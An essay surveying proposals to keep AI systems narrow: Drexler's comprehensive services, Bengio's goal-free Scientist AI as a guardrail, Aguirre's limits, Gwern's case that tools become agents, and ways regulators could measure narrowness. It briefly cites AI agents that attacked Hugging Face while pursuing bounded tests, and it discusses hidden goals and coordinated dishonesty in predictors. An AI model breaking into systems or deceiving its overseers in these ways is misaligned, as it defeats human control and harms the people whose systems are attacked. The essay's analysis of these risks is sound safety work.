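Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had come to take AI risk much more seriously. He gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Because of reinforcement learning, he had come to think that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. He had also been counting on people being able to see how a program reaches its answer, which seemed very hard with modern neural networks. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

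### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought it was misleading to picture a single superintelligent agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) describes a future of *comprehensive AI services*, in which many systems each do a bounded task and together can do anything a general agent could. One of these services develops new ones. If a company needs software to plan railway timetables, it asks the development service, which builds and tests a planner and then stops.

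For Drexler, a system is narrow if its task is narrow. A good translation system needs to know about law, cookery and football, but its job is still to turn one text into another. He concludes that a system with broad knowledge can still do safe, bounded work. He also argues that separate services can check and criticise one another, and that once these services exist, general agents "offer no compelling value".

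Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler at length, doubted this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while a combination of less powerful ones would be less able to compete with a unified agent.

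His example was writing the article itself, which required him to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a lot of other knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the sentences. Many services would also need the same basic abilities, so building them once would be cheaper.

Later developments support the second point, since many of the bounded services now on sale are the same general model with different instructions. Drexler's argument about tasks still holds, because a translation product can be safe if it can only return text. But a developer no longer has to build a general system out of narrow parts, which removes much of his practical reason for expecting services to prevail.

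### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's proposal is the most technically ambitious. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires three things, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goals and *affordances* (the actions available to a system). A chess program has a goal, to win, but almost no affordances. The paper proposes a *Scientist AI*, which would have intelligence but no goals and as few affordances as possible.

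It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that would explain the data $D$, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer $Y$ is to a question $X$. In standard notation,

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_{T}P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D)$$

where $P(T\mid D)$ is how probable theory $T$ is in light of the data. Suppose one theory, with probability 0.7, implies a 10% chance that a new drug will damage the liver, and another, with probability 0.3, implies a 60% chance. The right answer is 0.07 + 0.18, or 25%. There is only one right answer, so the system has no freedom to choose a different one because of its effects.

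The design also treats a sentence in the training data as something a person said, which may be false. The system has to explain why the person wrote it, and the best explanation may be that they were lying or mistaken. An ordinary language model learns to continue the text, whether or not it is true.

Predictions can change what they predict, as when an election forecast keeps voters at home. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the Scientist AI about an imaginary world in which nobody sees its prediction. They see it mainly as an aid to research and as a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. A guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so a Scientist AI would be a tool AI that, unlike AlphaFold, has to know a great deal about almost everything.

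Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea, and in the summer of 2026 his team published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a mathematical argument for its safety. The central property is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the system for what happens as a result of its answers. A traffic predictor that earned a higher score whenever its forecasts came true could learn to announce jams that drivers then caused by all taking the same detour. Training without that reward would not teach it to do this.

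The team also argues that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers. That would be very unlikely if the lies were independent, but a single cause could produce them all, as with the checks on the Soviet missile warning. The team answers that its training does not encourage coordinated lies and penalises the inaccuracy they would require. It proposes experiments to test these assumptions, which seems the right next step.

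LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its argument covers only whether the predictor itself would develop hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The original paper had already described how someone could make such an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carrying out each answer and reporting back what happened. LawZero is now working on agentic extensions itself, so even the leading advocates of AI without goals expect people to want systems that act.

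Money is another constraint. LawZero has raised a little over $35 million, much less than the leading companies spend on general agents. Bengio also doesn't think a technical solution would be enough. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

### Barring a combination of abilities

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes legal limits on AI systems. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he reads "AGI" as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that people should not build systems strong in all three. Systems with one or two of these would remain legal, with stricter rules as the risk increased. The table applies his idea to familiar systems, and its entries are rough judgements.

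| System | Acts by itself | Does many kinds of task | Very capable at what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes |
| Chess program | Only within the game | No | Yes |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot that only answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Increasingly | Yes, though unreliable |

This is a clearer target than "dangerous AI", and it would still allow nearly all the products that sceptics have in mind when they call AI narrow. The last two rows show its weakness. A chatbot and a coding agent may run on the same model, so a developer can build a prohibited system by connecting software that was already legal. Aguirre would therefore also limit the computing power used to train and run any one system, which is easier to measure than autonomy.

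In October 2025 his institute published a much shorter statement. It calls for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed it, and more than 100,000 other people signed later.

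The statement supports AI tools but doesn't call for AI to stay narrow. Developers could still build any general agent short of superintelligence, including those that attacked Hugging Face. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how scientists could reach one about a system nobody had been allowed to build. A law would need to settle these questions, though a short public statement doesn't have to.

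### Why customers want agents

The best-known reply to these proposals is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. Gwern argues that AI agents will beat tools because agents earn more and learn better.

The first reason is that people are slow, so their share of the work limits the speed of the whole process, as it does in partly automated research. This is a serious handicap in fields such as high-speed trading. People also stop being useful as the software improves. When people and computers played chess as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided many games. More generally, customers want a result, such as arriving at a destination, and accept advice, such as directions from Google Maps, only as a substitute.

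The second reason is that acting is a good way to learn. Suppose a program must find the temperature at which a material cracks, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and can test one sample at a time. If somebody else picks the temperatures at random, it may need about a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree. If it picks them itself, it can test 500 first, then 250 or 750, and halve the range each time. After $n$ tests the remaining range is

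$$\frac{1000}{2^{n}}$$

so ten tests are enough. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool.

That last step holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, and if learning this has no downside. AlphaFold shows that a tool can excel without becoming an agent, since it learned mostly from a fixed collection of protein structures. Large language models also get most of their knowledge from predicting existing text. An agent that needs a protein's shape can run AlphaFold, which remains a tool. So the argument about learning holds for some problems but much less for others.

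The economic argument has held up better. When GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, appeared in 2021, it only suggested code. In 2025 it gained a mode that edits files and runs commands. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with a similar agent three months later. In December 2025 Anthropic said that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Bengio told Fortune that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies make agents because their users want them and it makes business sense.

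The companion also claims that AI systems tend to become more "driven" as training makes them more effective. This may be true of language models that learn to complete long tasks. But successive versions of AlphaFold became more accurate without becoming driven, so the tendency must depend on the kind of training.

Customers still use tools. Even OpenAI's coding agents often fail or need help, so for much work a person with a good tool is still the better choice. Gwern allows for this exception, expecting agents to outcompete tools unless the agents are considerably worse. If agents become more reliable, the exception will apply to less work.

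Regulators can still enforce a rule when there is demand for what it forbids. They require two pilots on large passenger flights, for example, although airlines could save money with one. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters can slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will remain. AI systems therefore won't stay narrow by themselves, and someone would have to enforce the limit against companies that lose money by complying.

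### Narrow services that act together

A rule that applied only to single systems could also miss what they do in combination. A company could link one program that forecasts sales, a second that proposes the plan with the best forecast, a third that places orders and sends emails, and a fourth that records the results for the next round. Together they pursue a long-term goal, even though no single program does. If a supplier refuses an order, the loop finds another way to raise sales in the next round, even if nobody programmed that response.

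Drexler warned that the linked services in his own proposal might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and that there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. Ngo thought companies would create agent-like systems on purpose. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive involved. It may then give the combined system an open-ended aim such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

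The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a partial example, because each had its own bounded test but they acted together. They were general systems, however, so the incident shows what can happen when bounded tasks are combined, but is weaker evidence about programs that are each narrow. Four programs that can each only forecast, plan, order or record could seriously damage a company, but they couldn't decide to break into another company's servers.

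One way to test whether a set of linked programs acts as an agent is to put an obstacle in its way. If it repeatedly finds new routes to the same outcome, people should treat it as an agent, whatever its parts are called. A thermostat also passes this test to a small degree, so the range of routes matters too.

### What a rule would have to measure

A rule to keep AI systems narrow could not rely on their stated purpose, since a delivery company's chatbot may run on a model that can also write malware. Bengio and colleagues mention weakening an agent by confining its knowledge to one field, limiting its actions, or limiting how far ahead it can plan. Inspectors could try to measure each of these limits.

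For breadth, they could test a system on tasks outside its purpose. If it fails all $n$ of them, the highest success rate $p$ that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system failed all 300 tasks in a test, it could probably do fewer than 1% of tasks of that sort. But inspectors have to choose the tasks, and a model may fail a test that it would pass after a little more training or with a better prompt. Inspectors would also have to repeat the tests whenever a developer retrained the system, because even narrow training can change a general model's behaviour in other areas.

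Actions are easier to inspect. A regulator could list the files, accounts, machines and other programs that a system can reach, and count how many steps it takes before a person must approve one. This would also show how much human work it takes to keep a system narrow. If a person spent 30 seconds checking every step, an agent that takes 1,000 steps an hour would need more than eight hours of review for each hour of work, and companies would soon ask for permission to check only a few steps.

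Computing power is the most convenient measure of how general a system is, but the least informative. Published estimates put the computation used to train AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that plays only Go, within a factor of about two of that used to train the general language model GPT-3. A limit on computing power would restrict the largest models, whatever they do, and would gradually stop catching dangerous ones as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation.

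None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 requires developers to keep a system narrow. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to identifying the relevant properties. It defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do, and its criteria for the strictest category include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Training with more than $10^{25}$ calculations also puts a model in that category by default. Developers must then assess and reduce the risks, but they may leave the model as general and autonomous as before. California's law on catastrophic risks requires only disclosure. The voluntary promises that AI companies have made to the White House since 2023 cover areas such as testing, security and oversight, and leave the companies free to build general agents.

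Some older rules limit particular uses. American regulators approve medical software for a stated purpose, so a company with approval for a program that looks for strokes on brain scans can't simply start selling it to diagnose cancer. Biden and Xi's promise to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons limits autonomy for that one decision. Extending either approach to general agents would mean approving what a system can access and do, as well as its stated purpose.
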